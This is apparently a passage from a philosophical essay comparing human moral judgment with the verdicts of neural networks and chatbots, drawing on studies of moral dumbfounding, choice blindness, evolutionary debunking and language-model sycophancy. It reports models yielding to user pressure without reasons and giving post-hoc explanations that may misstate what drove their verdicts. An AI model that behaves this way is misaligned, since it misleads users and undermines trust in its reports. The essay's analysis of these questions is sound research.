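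The remark doesn't remove the need to give a first reason, however, or specify where stopping is acceptable. "It hurts him" seems a fair place to stop, but "he owns a green coat" does not. McDowell's "But don't you see?" is also more persuasive after someone has described the case well than at the start.

### Answering to other people

Some philosophers ask for more. *Asymmetric Communication* draws on Robert Brandom, who understands meaning through the "game of giving and asking for reasons". When the neighbor says that the son did wrong, she commits herself to a claim that other people may challenge. If the son replies that his mother released him, the neighbor must answer him or withdraw the claim. The others keep track of her commitments and whether she is still entitled to them.

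*Asymmetric Communication* argues that language models are not participants in this game. People decide whether a model's output is correct and bear responsibility for it, and the output counts only if people take it up. A more capable model would not change this, because the paper's condition concerns a participant's position, not its behavior. To make a commitment, a participant must be open to challenge and sanction and bear the consequences of losing its entitlement. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in that position.

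This view seems plausible as an account of accountability, but less so as an account of judgment. If new institutions could supply what a system lacks, the system might acquire judgment without any change in how it reaches its verdicts. Huck is also an awkward case for this view, because he would have had no answer when his neighbors challenged him, but he would still have been right to protect Jim.

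A defender could say that judges must answer to anyone with a good objection, rather than to whoever happens to be nearby. This version of the demand is better, but it mostly requires a judge to change her verdict when someone raises a good objection. A tester can check whether she does, and the demand now depends less on her social position.

The case for requiring people to state their reasons is strongest when they make decisions for others. If a court never gave reasons, the losing side would have nothing to appeal against, even if every ruling were correct.

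### People who can't say why

If every judge had to be able to state her reasons, moral dumbfounding would be a serious problem for people. In 2000, Haidt and two colleagues interviewed some 30 American students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. At first, 20% of the students said that what the siblings did was OK. An interviewer then argued against the others' reasons, and by the end 32% said it was OK. The remaining 68% became the usual estimate of how many people are dumbfounded.

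In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman argue that most of these students probably had reasons. They first asked 24 students how believable the story was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the pair would keep the secret (an average of 83) but doubted that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences (20).

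They then interviewed 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. The interviewer reminded them of the precautions and told them it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody who heard this changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons students endorsed from a list fell from about two to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 expected the act to have bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

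In a third study, Royzman and his co-authors looked for people who really had no reason available for their verdict. Only 14 of 53 students accepted that the act was harmless and thought that harmless violations of a moral norm were acceptable. Four of the 14 had still said that the act was not OK. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one explained that he had only meant to report what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded person out of 53.

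The studies are good evidence that the 68% figure is far too high. They also use a generous test of having a reason, since a student passes if she expects harm, whether or not that expectation led to her verdict. Royzman and his co-authors accept that some students may have inferred the harm from the wrongness. Those students could cite the expected harm in support of their verdict, but that expectation would not have led to it.

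In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) defend a smaller version of the effect. They say Royzman's method wrongly excludes too many people from the count, with an error rate of 50%. In their own studies, participants read a story and three counterarguments, then said either that nothing was wrong, that the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. About half of 42 Chinese students and half of 181 Indian participants admitted having no reason for their verdict on at least one of four stories. In a group of 253 people, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, 39% did.

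The stories this last group read included the one about the son and his mother's grave. Of the 225 people who answered the final question about it, 159 said he had done nothing wrong, 44 said he had and they could give a reason, and 22 said he had but they couldn't think of a reason. So a third of the people who condemned him couldn't say why, a larger share than for any other story in the study. Some of them may have had a reason but lost confidence in it after reading the counterarguments.

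Those 22 people still seem to have made a judgment about the son. Perhaps people who make judgments should be able to state their reasons most of the time, and these studies suggest that most people can.

### People who defend the opposite of what they said

People who can give reasons for a verdict may not have been moved by those reasons. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with a magic trick. They approached 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

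The statements were on a clipboard. When a participant folded the first page over the back, a patch of glue there pulled off a slip of paper, revealing reversed versions of some statements underneath. The participant's ratings stayed the same, but "forbidden", for example, had become "permitted". The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the opposite.

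Participants failed to correct slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% of them accepted at least one. Many also argued for their new position. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. For 53% of participants, all three agreed that at least one explanation supported the opposite of the original view. People noticed more reversals when their opinions were strong, but they still missed about a third when they had chosen 1 or 9. People who said they had strong moral convictions in general noticed no more reversals than anyone else.

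If someone said that the government shouldn't monitor email, their later explanation of why it should can't be what led them to that answer. The participants apparently made a case for whatever answer appeared on the page as theirs, and many did so fluently. This doesn't show that people's explanations are usually false, because when nobody has switched the page, the considerations that come to mind may well be the ones that mattered when they answered. People may also see merit in both sides of a difficult issue. But fluency and sincerity are poor evidence that an explanation is accurate.

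Hall and colleagues point out that the results are also hard to reconcile with theories that moral verdicts come from gut feelings. If the participants had had such feelings about email surveillance, the reversed statement should have felt wrong to them.

### Explanations from language models

A language model can nearly always give reasons for a verdict, so giving them is an easy test for it to pass. Researchers are more interested in whether those reasons are faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the verdict.

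*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasoning that models wrote before a decision with the explanations they wrote after one. The study used 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups. The groups had one to five members and varied in age, gender, fitness and social status. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Half were consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and half were deontological, concerning duties, rights or fairness.

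The researchers scored each model's reasons from −1, if all of them were deontological, to 1, if all were consequentialist. They also scored its choices from 0, if it always saved a single person over a larger group, to 1, if it always saved the larger group. The averages were:

| Order | Balance of reasons | Preference for the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first, then decision | 0.05 | 0.79 |
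| Decision first, then reasons | 0.23 | 0.64 |

The 0.05 for reasoning before decisions is close to an even split, although the paper's abstract describes that reasoning as favoring deontological principles. The mismatch in the second row is clearer. Models that decided first saved the larger group less often, yet wrote more about consequences. Samway and colleagues suggest that these models may have decided by associations learned in training, such as those between kinds of people and their value, and then produced a consequentialist defense. That would resemble what happened with the clipboard, but the experiment didn't look inside the models to check.

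The reasons a model gave before deciding also predicted its choices better than the reasons it gave afterward. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning written beforehand is more faithful, but note that they can't establish what caused what. We should expect some connection, because a model that reasons first has that reasoning in its context when it answers. The reasoning could still leave out something that influenced both the reasoning and the choice. Samway and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models don't consistently base their answers on the reasoning they write.

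Sorting reasons by moral theory can also mislead. Models whose justifications often included the equal value of every life, which the researchers classed as a deontological reason, tended to save the larger group more often. A person who thinks that all lives matter equally might do the same, so the label is of little use in telling which choice the reason supports.

There is some evidence that models can report on themselves. *Asymmetric Communication* reviews studies in which models that had acquired a tendency through fine-tuning could describe it when asked. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the internal activity that represents a known concept into a model and checked whether the model's reports about itself changed. Lindsey found a limited form of self-awareness that was highly unreliable and depended on context.

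Changing one detail of the promise case can also test a model's explanations. If the model's explanation for excusing the son is that his mother released him, but the verdict is the same without the release, the release probably didn't produce the verdict. If adding a description of a foul smell changes the verdict but the explanation mentions only promises, the explanation leaves out something that affected the verdict.

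People would often fail such tests too, which is a problem for the argument against the analogy. Chatbots can often justify a verdict if that only means stating considerations that support it. If it means correctly reporting what led to the verdict, many human judges sometimes fail, and they may not know when they have.

### Justifying a bias

An inductive bias can't state reasons, but someone can ask a network's designer to defend the bias. She has a good defense if it leads the network to recognize birds by their shape and not by the background.

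Defending a bias by its past success requires further assumptions. Suppose a designer made a network favor simple moral rules and defends this by saying that simple rules have done well on earlier problems. If none of those problems involved a promise to the dead, her record fits "simple rules do well except with promises to the dead" as well as it fits "simple rules do well". To prefer the generalization without the exception, she needs another bias, which she could also be asked to defend.

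David Hume raised a problem of this kind about all reasoning from past experience. Logic can't guarantee that such reasoning will succeed, because it could fail without contradiction. Appealing to its past success assumes what is in question. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the no-free-lunch theorems to the first part of this argument, about logic.

They also discuss a reply to Hume by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Hume thought that all reasoning from experience depends on the single assumption that nature is uniform. Sober objects that every such inference needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one, just as everyone has a mother but no one woman is everybody's mother. The designer of the bird program, for example, has to assume something about birds, not about the whole universe.

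This avoids the circle but leaves a regress, because she can defend her assumption about birds only by another inference, which has its own assumptions. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling than the circle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the matter, but they agree that defending particular assumptions is much closer to what people do in real inquiries.

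Their own proposal is that many learning methods take two inputs, the data and a set of hypotheses that the user supplies. One can then ask whether a method makes good use of whatever hypotheses it receives. Bayesian learning is one of their examples. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates these probabilities as data come in. For the promise record, a user might begin like this:

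| An act is wrong when... | Starting probability | The son's act |
|---|---|---|
| it breaks a promise | 40% | wrong |
| it hurts someone | 20% | permissible |
| it does both | 10% | permissible |
| it does either | 30% | wrong |

All four rules fit the record perfectly, so the record leaves their probabilities unchanged. The chance that the son did wrong is 40% plus 30%, or 70%. A Bayesian learner therefore answers "wrong" and, given these probabilities, has a 30% chance of error. A learner that always chose the less probable verdict would have a 70% chance of error. Anyone who accepts the starting probabilities has a reason to prefer the Bayesian learner, whatever the no-free-lunch theorems imply about learners that work from data alone.

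The method also specifies how to learn from another case. Suppose somebody hurts a person without breaking a promise, and everyone agrees that this is wrong. That eliminates the first and third rules. With only the second and fourth left, their probabilities rise from 20% and 30% to 40% and 60%, so the chance that the son did wrong falls to 60%.

This defends the method but not the starting probabilities. If the user had started with 10%, 40%, 20% and 30%, in the order of the table, the chance that the son did wrong would have been only 40%, and the original record would have led to "permissible" instead.

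Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish two attitudes to the starting probabilities. A user who treats them as her real beliefs must also believe that the Bayesian answer is the best available. Most practitioners choose them partly for convenience and can rely on weaker guarantees, for example that the learner will approach the best hypothesis in the set as data accumulate. But we could never distinguish the four rules by adding more cases like those in the promise record.

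Sterkenburg and Grünwald also defend a method that picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on past cases. This method doesn't help the son, because none of the four rules makes any errors on those cases. It doesn't help with any other new case either, since a case is new only if ways of judging that fit the past disagree about it. The user therefore needs another basis for preferring one rule, and her defense of that preference will have to be partly moral. She might say, for example, that she gave "both" a low probability because it would let people hurt others whenever no promise forbids it.

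In an ordinary neural network, nobody writes such probabilities down, but the architecture, the encoding and the starting weights play a similar role. Some of these choices are easier to defend than others. A programmer who codes solemn promises as 2 can argue that solemnity matters, but she has no comparable reason for choosing one random seed for the starting weights over another.

### Justifying a sense of similarity

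The neighbor's position is similar. When she treats a promise to a dead woman like any other promise, she relies on her sense of which cases are alike. The rule "It is wrong to break a promise to a living person" might also have fitted everything she had seen before. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point in 1954 that even if we knew we were justified in extending past patterns into the future, we still wouldn't know which ones to extend, because the past contains many patterns that lead to different predictions.

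If the neighbor says she grew up thinking of promises this way, she explains her sense of similarity but doesn't defend it. If she says this sense has served her well with other promises, she assumes that those promises resemble this one in the way that matters, which is what a skeptic would question.

She can still examine part of it while relying on the rest. Suppose she notices that she judges broken promises more harshly outside her own family. She can ask whether anything about those cases supports the harsher verdicts, and change her mind if nothing does. This takes many of her other moral views for granted, but she can question some of those later.

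A programmer can examine a network in much the same way, by training it with different seeds and encodings and asking whether anything supports the resulting differences in its verdicts. The network with two weights can't examine itself this way. A chatbot can write out such an examination, but someone would have to check whether the text affected its later verdicts.

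## Contingent, fixed and arbitrary ways of going on

The neighbor can examine her sense of similarity only piece by piece, so at any given time she relies on leanings she hasn't defended. So does anyone who defends a network's bias. The argument against the analogy nevertheless calls only the network's behavior fixed and arbitrary. Applied to a verdict on the son, that could mean any of three things:

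- The verdict could have been otherwise.
- Something morally irrelevant settled it.
- Nobody can correct it.

One of these complaints can apply when another does not. A judge who tosses a coin decides arbitrarily, but her decision is not fixed, because a higher court can overrule her. A belief that someone holds because of where she happened to go to school is contingent, but it may not be arbitrary, since she may have had excellent teachers.

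### From contingent to arbitrary

The neighbor's verdict and the network's could both have been otherwise. The network with two weights condemns the son from one pair of starting weights and excuses him if the programmer swaps them. The neighbor might well have excused him if she had grown up in another city. It is tempting to argue like this:

1. With a different upbringing, the neighbor would have excused the son.
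2. His act and its circumstances would have been exactly the same.
3. So her verdict is arbitrary.

The conclusion doesn't follow. A woman who believes that whales are mammals might have thought they were fish if she had been born in 1500, even though whales would have been the same. Her belief still isn't arbitrary, because her teachers had better evidence than people had then. The argument about the neighbor also needs the premise that her actual upbringing was no better a guide to what the son ought to have done than the one she might have had.

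Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, suggests where such a premise might come from. People often feel uneasy when they discover that one of their beliefs depends on some arbitrary feature of their background. Mogensen argues that if the discovery gives them a reason to doubt the belief, it does so because of disagreement. On this view, the neighbor should worry because thoughtful people elsewhere disagree with her. Mogensen thinks the view can also explain why people feel the same unease when nobody seems to disagree, and why learning about one's background should matter if the reason for doubt comes from disagreement. Learning about her upbringing might matter, for example, because it takes away the neighbor's grounds for thinking that the others made the mistake.

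The further premise is plainly true of two small networks that differ only in their starting weights. Both fit the record perfectly, and nothing favors one over the other. The neighbor can look for a difference between herself and the Philadelphia students. Perhaps she has buried a parent and most of them haven't. They could reply that she mistakes a local custom for a duty. She may lose that exchange, but she has something to argue about, whereas the programmer can't use the starting weights to argue for either network.

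### Pigs in medical experiments

The further premise assumes that there is a truth about the son to which an upbringing could be a guide. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, considers what follows if there is sometimes no such truth. His essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* treats philosophy partly as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. Our intuitions and practices show us how to apply a concept to a limited range of cases, much as training data do for a network. The further a case is from that range, the less sure we are how to apply the concept, or what would count as applying it consistently.

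People with different values will disagree about whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Carlsmith adds that people who start from the same values could also disagree, because they refine and extend those values differently. For example, two people who both oppose unnecessary suffering may disagree about whether a small chance of a cure makes the pigs' suffering necessary. Carlsmith doubts that our existing moral practice has a single correct extension to this case. We can still prefer one way of extending it because that way is, in some sense, ours. That way is probably complicated and contingent, and we may not be able to describe it.

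This is why he writes of "human-like" philosophy instead of "good" or "correct" philosophy. If he is right, teaching an AI this kind of philosophy may be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching her mathematics. This is close to Cavell's view that we carry words into new contexts through shared responses, not by a rule.

It also suggests how a way of going on can be contingent without being arbitrary to the people who follow it. English speakers could have ended up saying "goed", but someone speaking English has a good reason to say "went". Moral practice is a harder case, because the people around Huckleberry Finn also had their own way of going on. Carlsmith can answer that our way includes revising what we do, as when someone who thought eating meat was fine decides on reflection that it is wrong. This answer helps only if the community's methods of reflection are good enough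 to find its mistakes.

Carlsmith also admits that different people might extend the same concepts differently, even after reflection. He compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" with the question of whose wishes an AI should follow, and leaves both open. If people in Recife and Philadelphia would still disagree about promises to the dead after thinking it over, there is no single human way of extending the promise record to the son.

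### A share in human responses, or an imitation

The network with two weights does not share any human way of going on. A chatbot might, since it first learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to know how people would extend their concepts, and worries more about whether the AIs would extend them that way.

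In another essay of the same series, Carlsmith argues that early training on human text plausibly gives models human-like versions of concepts such as honesty. This makes those concepts more likely to shape what the models do, but a model could have the concept of honesty without being motivated by it. He thinks the motives of current models may well turn out to be strange. Image classifiers are reliable enough for ordinary use but misclassify certain altered pictures that would not fool a person, and a model's concept of honesty could fail in a similar way.

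A chatbot may be able to predict that the neighbor will condemn the son and that a student in Philadelphia will excuse him. An anthropologist could also predict both responses without sharing either. To share one, the chatbot would have to go on in the same way when it gives its own verdicts, including on cases that nobody has written about. The invented island where people return stones to release one another from promises would be a small test of this.

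If a model passed many such tests, calling it an imitator would be a weaker criticism than it sounds, because someone who imitates a way of extending past verdicts, and not only the verdicts themselves, can go on to new cases. Children presumably begin by imitating too. McDowell could still object that the model stands outside the life that gives moral words their force, and more correct extensions would not answer that objection. There is also some reason to doubt how firm a model's hold on human responses is. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 on risky financial data made it misbehave well beyond finance, and writing bad financial advice seems unlikely to change a person's conduct so broadly.

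### Random seeds and natural selection

The complaint that something irrelevant settled the verdict is easiest to make about a random seed, because a seed has nothing to do with promises. Language models also respond to features of a story that seem irrelevant. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers rewrote 2,939 everyday disputes from Reddit while keeping each underlying conflict the same. In 37.9% of the disputes, the verdict stayed the same after small changes of wording but flipped when the point of view changed. Some of these flips may not be mistakes, because who tells a story can affect what a reader infers about the situation.

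In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) raises a similar suspicion about people. Nearly everywhere, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone's kindness is a reason to be kind in return. Hardly anyone thinks it is a reason to harm that person. Natural selection could explain this, since creatures that attacked their offspring and their helpers would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel that a companion who has groomed them or shared food should get help in return.

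Street thinks selection shaped basic inclinations to feel that one thing calls for another, and that our moral judgments grew out of these inclinations. She doesn't claim that genes determine whole moral judgments, which vary mostly with culture and upbringing, and she says that her evolutionary claims are partly speculative.

Her target is realism about value, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our attitudes about value. A realist has to explain how natural selection is related to these truths, and Street thinks both available answers fail:

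- If there is no relation, selection has pushed our judgments in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, so most of them are probably mistaken. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer.
- If selection favored ancestors who could grasp the truths, realism needs a scientific claim that Street considers worse than its rival. Caring for one's children would have spread because it helped them survive, whether or not anybody ought to do it.

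Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate debunking arguments with an example. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she once took a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief might still be true, but she no longer has good grounds for it. Some debunking arguments, like Street's, apply to all our values, while others apply only to a few, such as the desire for retribution or a preference for our own species.

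A debunker could make a narrow argument against the neighbor's judgment that she should keep her promise. Perhaps people came to take promises seriously because those who broke them lost the help of the people they had let down. The mother is dead and can't withdraw her help, so the neighbor may be extending to the dead an inclination that evolved for dealing with the living. This explanation is speculative, and the neighbor could accept it and still think the promise binds. But it would be odd for her to dismiss it if she also rejects a network's verdict because of its starting weights.

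### Replies to the evolutionary argument

Some realists defend the claim that moral attitudes track moral facts. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this claim are flawed. *Darwinian Normative Skepticism* distinguishes two popular replies of this kind. One says that there was selection *for* reliable moral dispositions, and the other only that there was selection *of* them. A sieve, for example, selects for small stones. If all the small stones in a pile happen to be white, there is also selection of white stones, although their color made no difference.

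So evolution might have favored caring parents simply because their children survived, and those parents might also be right to care. The paper argues that both replies are problematic and that the more modest one is unacceptable in principle. An obvious worry about the modest reply is that we can't tell that the favored dispositions are reliable without using the moral views that the debunker questions.

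In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) picks a particular claim about value and argues that a realist can accept one of Street's options if the claim is true and the other if it is false. He thinks that either way, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced. Dale and Saad also mention philosophers who reject debunking arguments because these arguments would discredit too many of our other beliefs, and suggest that rejecting an argument may be more reasonable than giving up a large part of what we believe.

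A random seed is harder to defend in any of these ways. Every set of starting weights can end up fitting the promise record perfectly, so the record doesn't favor weights that lead to true verdicts on the son. Natural selection at least worked on creatures who had to raise children and cooperate, and both matter morally on almost any view. People can also reflect on what they inherited, and Street counts this reflection as a separate influence. An encoding falls somewhere between a seed and an inherited tendency, because a programmer who gives solemn promises a larger number has at least chosen a feature that may matter.

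Chatbots learn from human writing, so they inherit the flaws in human values. Dale and Saad conclude that anyone who aligns an AI with human values must either decide which of those values survive debunking or let the AI decide. Both options are difficult. An AI that learns to give up favoritism toward humans because tribal instincts produced it might also discard warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. Dale and Saad say that an AI would need carefully tuned inductive biases to respond appropriately to debunking arguments. Examples of good and bad debunking arguments don't settle how to judge new ones, just as the promise record doesn't settle the son's case.

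### What rightness depends on

For a realist, the son either did wrong or didn't, whatever anybody thinks. With random starting weights, the two-weight network condemns him about half the time, so its chance of being right is about one half either way. The realist can say exactly why this is arbitrary, because the truth makes no difference to the odds. She then has to show that the neighbor's verdict is better connected to the truth than the network's. If none of the replies to Street works, it may not be. If one does, human judges have an advantage, and a model that learned from them might share it, as a student can know things because her teachers do.

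The answer changes for someone who thinks moral truth depends on a standpoint. Street describes one such view, on which something is a reason for a person if she would still judge it to be one after working all her judgments into a stable, coherent whole. On this view, evolution and upbringing helped create the standpoint that makes her verdicts right or wrong, so they needn't have led her away from the truth. Dale and Saad make a comparison with etiquette. Nobody thinks history has misled us about its real rules, because our attitudes settle what those rules are.

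A random seed is not part of the neighbor's standpoint. If she asked a network for advice about the son, its verdict would be arbitrary from her standpoint unless it matched what she would think on reflection. The critic of networks therefore has a better case here than under realism, but only if the network has no standpoint of its own. A machine with evaluative attitudes could have reasons that people don't have, and its seed would have helped shape those reasons much as the neighbor's childhood shaped hers. The network with two weights has no such attitudes, and people disagree about whether chatbots do.

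Dale and Saad warn that debunking can still undermine moral beliefs on standpoint views. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief on reflection if she knew all the facts about how it evolved. Her belief is then mistaken by the standard of her own standpoint, and those facts are evidence against it.

### Whether anyone can correct the verdict

A new fact or a good argument can change the neighbor's mind about the son. Experience can too, as when people who love a gay friend give up a long-held view. Philosophers call the more systematic kind of revision "reflective equilibrium", a term from John Rawls. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes it as repeatedly revising one's principles and one's judgments about cases until they no longer conflict. The "wide" version, which *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025)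 sets out, also includes background theories, such as a view about whether anything can harm the dead. These theories should have support that is largely independent of the moral views they help to test.

Suppose the neighbor explains her verdict by the principle that a promise to the dead binds as much as any other. A friend mentions a young widow who promised her dying husband never to remarry, and is now in love. The neighbor can't bring herself to condemn the widow. She could change that judgment, but she decides instead that her principle was too strong, and that nobody can use a deathbed promise to govern the rest of someone's life. A promise to visit a grave every week for life now looks rather like that kind of promise. If she also comes to believe that nothing can harm the dead, she may excuse the son, though perhaps she will still think he should have gone more often.

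Reflective equilibrium makes the neighbor's verdict less fixed but no less contingent. No part of the process automatically overrides the others, so people who start with different views may reach different conclusions. Carlsmith notes that philosophers can disagree about how to reconcile their intuitions and principles.

The network with two weights can't do any of this, though its programmer can still correct its verdicts by adding a case and training it again. A chatbot's weights also stay fixed while people use it, but its answer depends on the conversation as well as on the case, so the story of the widow might change its verdict on the son. That change normally ends with the conversation, unless the developer saves it somehow, whereas the neighbor takes what she has learned to the next case.

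Developers could try to train a model toward better moral reasoning, but making it more consistent isn't enough. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a small Google model argue about dilemmas from classic novels, judge its own arguments in pairs, and learn from the winners. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict less often in ambiguous cases, down from 14.3% to 6.6%. But a more serious inconsistency barely changed. The model still sided with the narrator of a dispute whichever party told the story, at a rate of 44.0%, compared with 45.3% before training. It also accepted users' framing of a problem more often and did slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables.

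### Correction and yielding

Suppose a chatbot condemns the son, and the user replies that his mother had released him. If the chatbot changes its verdict because of the release, the user has corrected it. If the user says only "I'm fairly confident he did nothing wrong" and the verdict changes, the chatbot has probably yielded to pressure. The distinction isn't always clear, because another person's disagreement can be some evidence, especially in a close case. A chatbot that never changes its verdict isn't necessarily a good judge, since it may ignore reasons as well as pressure.

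Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured yielding in 11 recent models on 240 short moral stories. ("Sycophancy" is the usual name for a model's tendency to agree with its users.) They replayed each conversation with and without one line of pushback, so that they could subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. Some lines stated the opposite verdict, and others questioned the model's answer without stating one. None gave a reason. The table shows how much two of these lines increased the share of changed verdicts, in percentage points:

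| Model | User states the opposite view fairly confidently | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

So a model that resists one kind of pressure may give in to another. The effects were about 40 points larger when the model's own answers had been divided than when they had all agreed. That would make some sense if models treated the user's view as evidence in close cases, but Claude Sonnet 5 also changed its answers on questions it had seemed sure of. It had said 21 times out of 21 that it was acceptable for the narrator of one story to clean an open wound with water, but after a single line of contrary opinion it answered "wrong". Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers on any of the moral stories.

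Huang and Zhang could separate correction from yielding more directly in arithmetic, because the problems have right answers. When a user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched without showing any new calculation, and when given a contrary opinion it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Simply counting changed answers would miss this difference between the two models.

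Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tried to make the same distinction for moral questions. They told nine mostly older models that experts or a majority favored one of two answers, and compared pressure toward a benchmark's answer with pressure away from it:

| Questions | Wrong answers changed under helpful pressure | Right answers changed under misleading pressure |
|---|---|---|
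| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

On moral questions, the direction of the pressure made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason first raised both moral figures to about 51%, and telling them to judge independently lowered both to about 17%. But before any pressure, the models had agreed with the benchmark on only 50.3% of the moral questions, no better than guessing, so there is little reason to expect their changes of mind to track it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they would treat a good moral reason and a bad one alike.

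In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave models arguments about moral dilemmas. Eight models answered 78 dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, including whether someone may break a promise to prevent significant harm to others. The models moved readily toward views one or two points from their own, but much less toward distant ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted a position four or more points away in 157 trials. Differences in the quality of the arguments, as rated by another model, explained little of this pattern. A distant view may be right, so a judge who discounts views for being distant will miss some of the corrections she needs most.

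Wang and Koch also found that a model's answer depended on whose view it was told it was considering. They gave GPT-4o a position it had not preferred. The model adopted the position 91% of the time when they described it as the model's own earlier answer, 44% when they attributed it to the user and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. This resembles the clipboard trick, in which people defended reversed opinions they took to be their own. The attribution effect was much smaller in most of the newer models.

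In another of their studies, three copies of a model argued against its view. The less capable models dropped below 50% confidence in their original answer in 91.5% of trials, compared with 41.5% for the more capable ones. Some of the more capable models became more confident than usual when one copy took their side against the other two. Wang and Koch call these patterns "inherited rather than rational", since closeness, ownership and numbers are not evidence. That is a little too strong about numbers, because agreement among independent judges can be evidence. But these judges were hardly independent, since they were copies of one model and researchers had assigned their positions.

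Even the order of speaking can determine whether a model seems stubborn. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models debate who was to blame in 1,000 disputes from Reddit. When both answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of disputes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 tended to agree with the model that had already spoken. As the models came to agree, they cited more of the same values, either because they had persuaded each other or because they had picked up each other's words along with the verdict.

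People also yield to confident friends and unanimous groups, but argument can correct them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one experiment on factual questions, reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The weaker models tested mostly made no comparable gain.

A fairer test of moral correction would vary the reason and keep the pressure the same. A user could tell a chatbot in some conversations that the mother released her son from his promise, and in others, just as firmly, that he owned a green coat. If both remarks changed the verdict equally often, the chatbot would be yielding to pressure. If only the remark about the promise changed it, the user would have corrected the chatbot despite its fixed weights.
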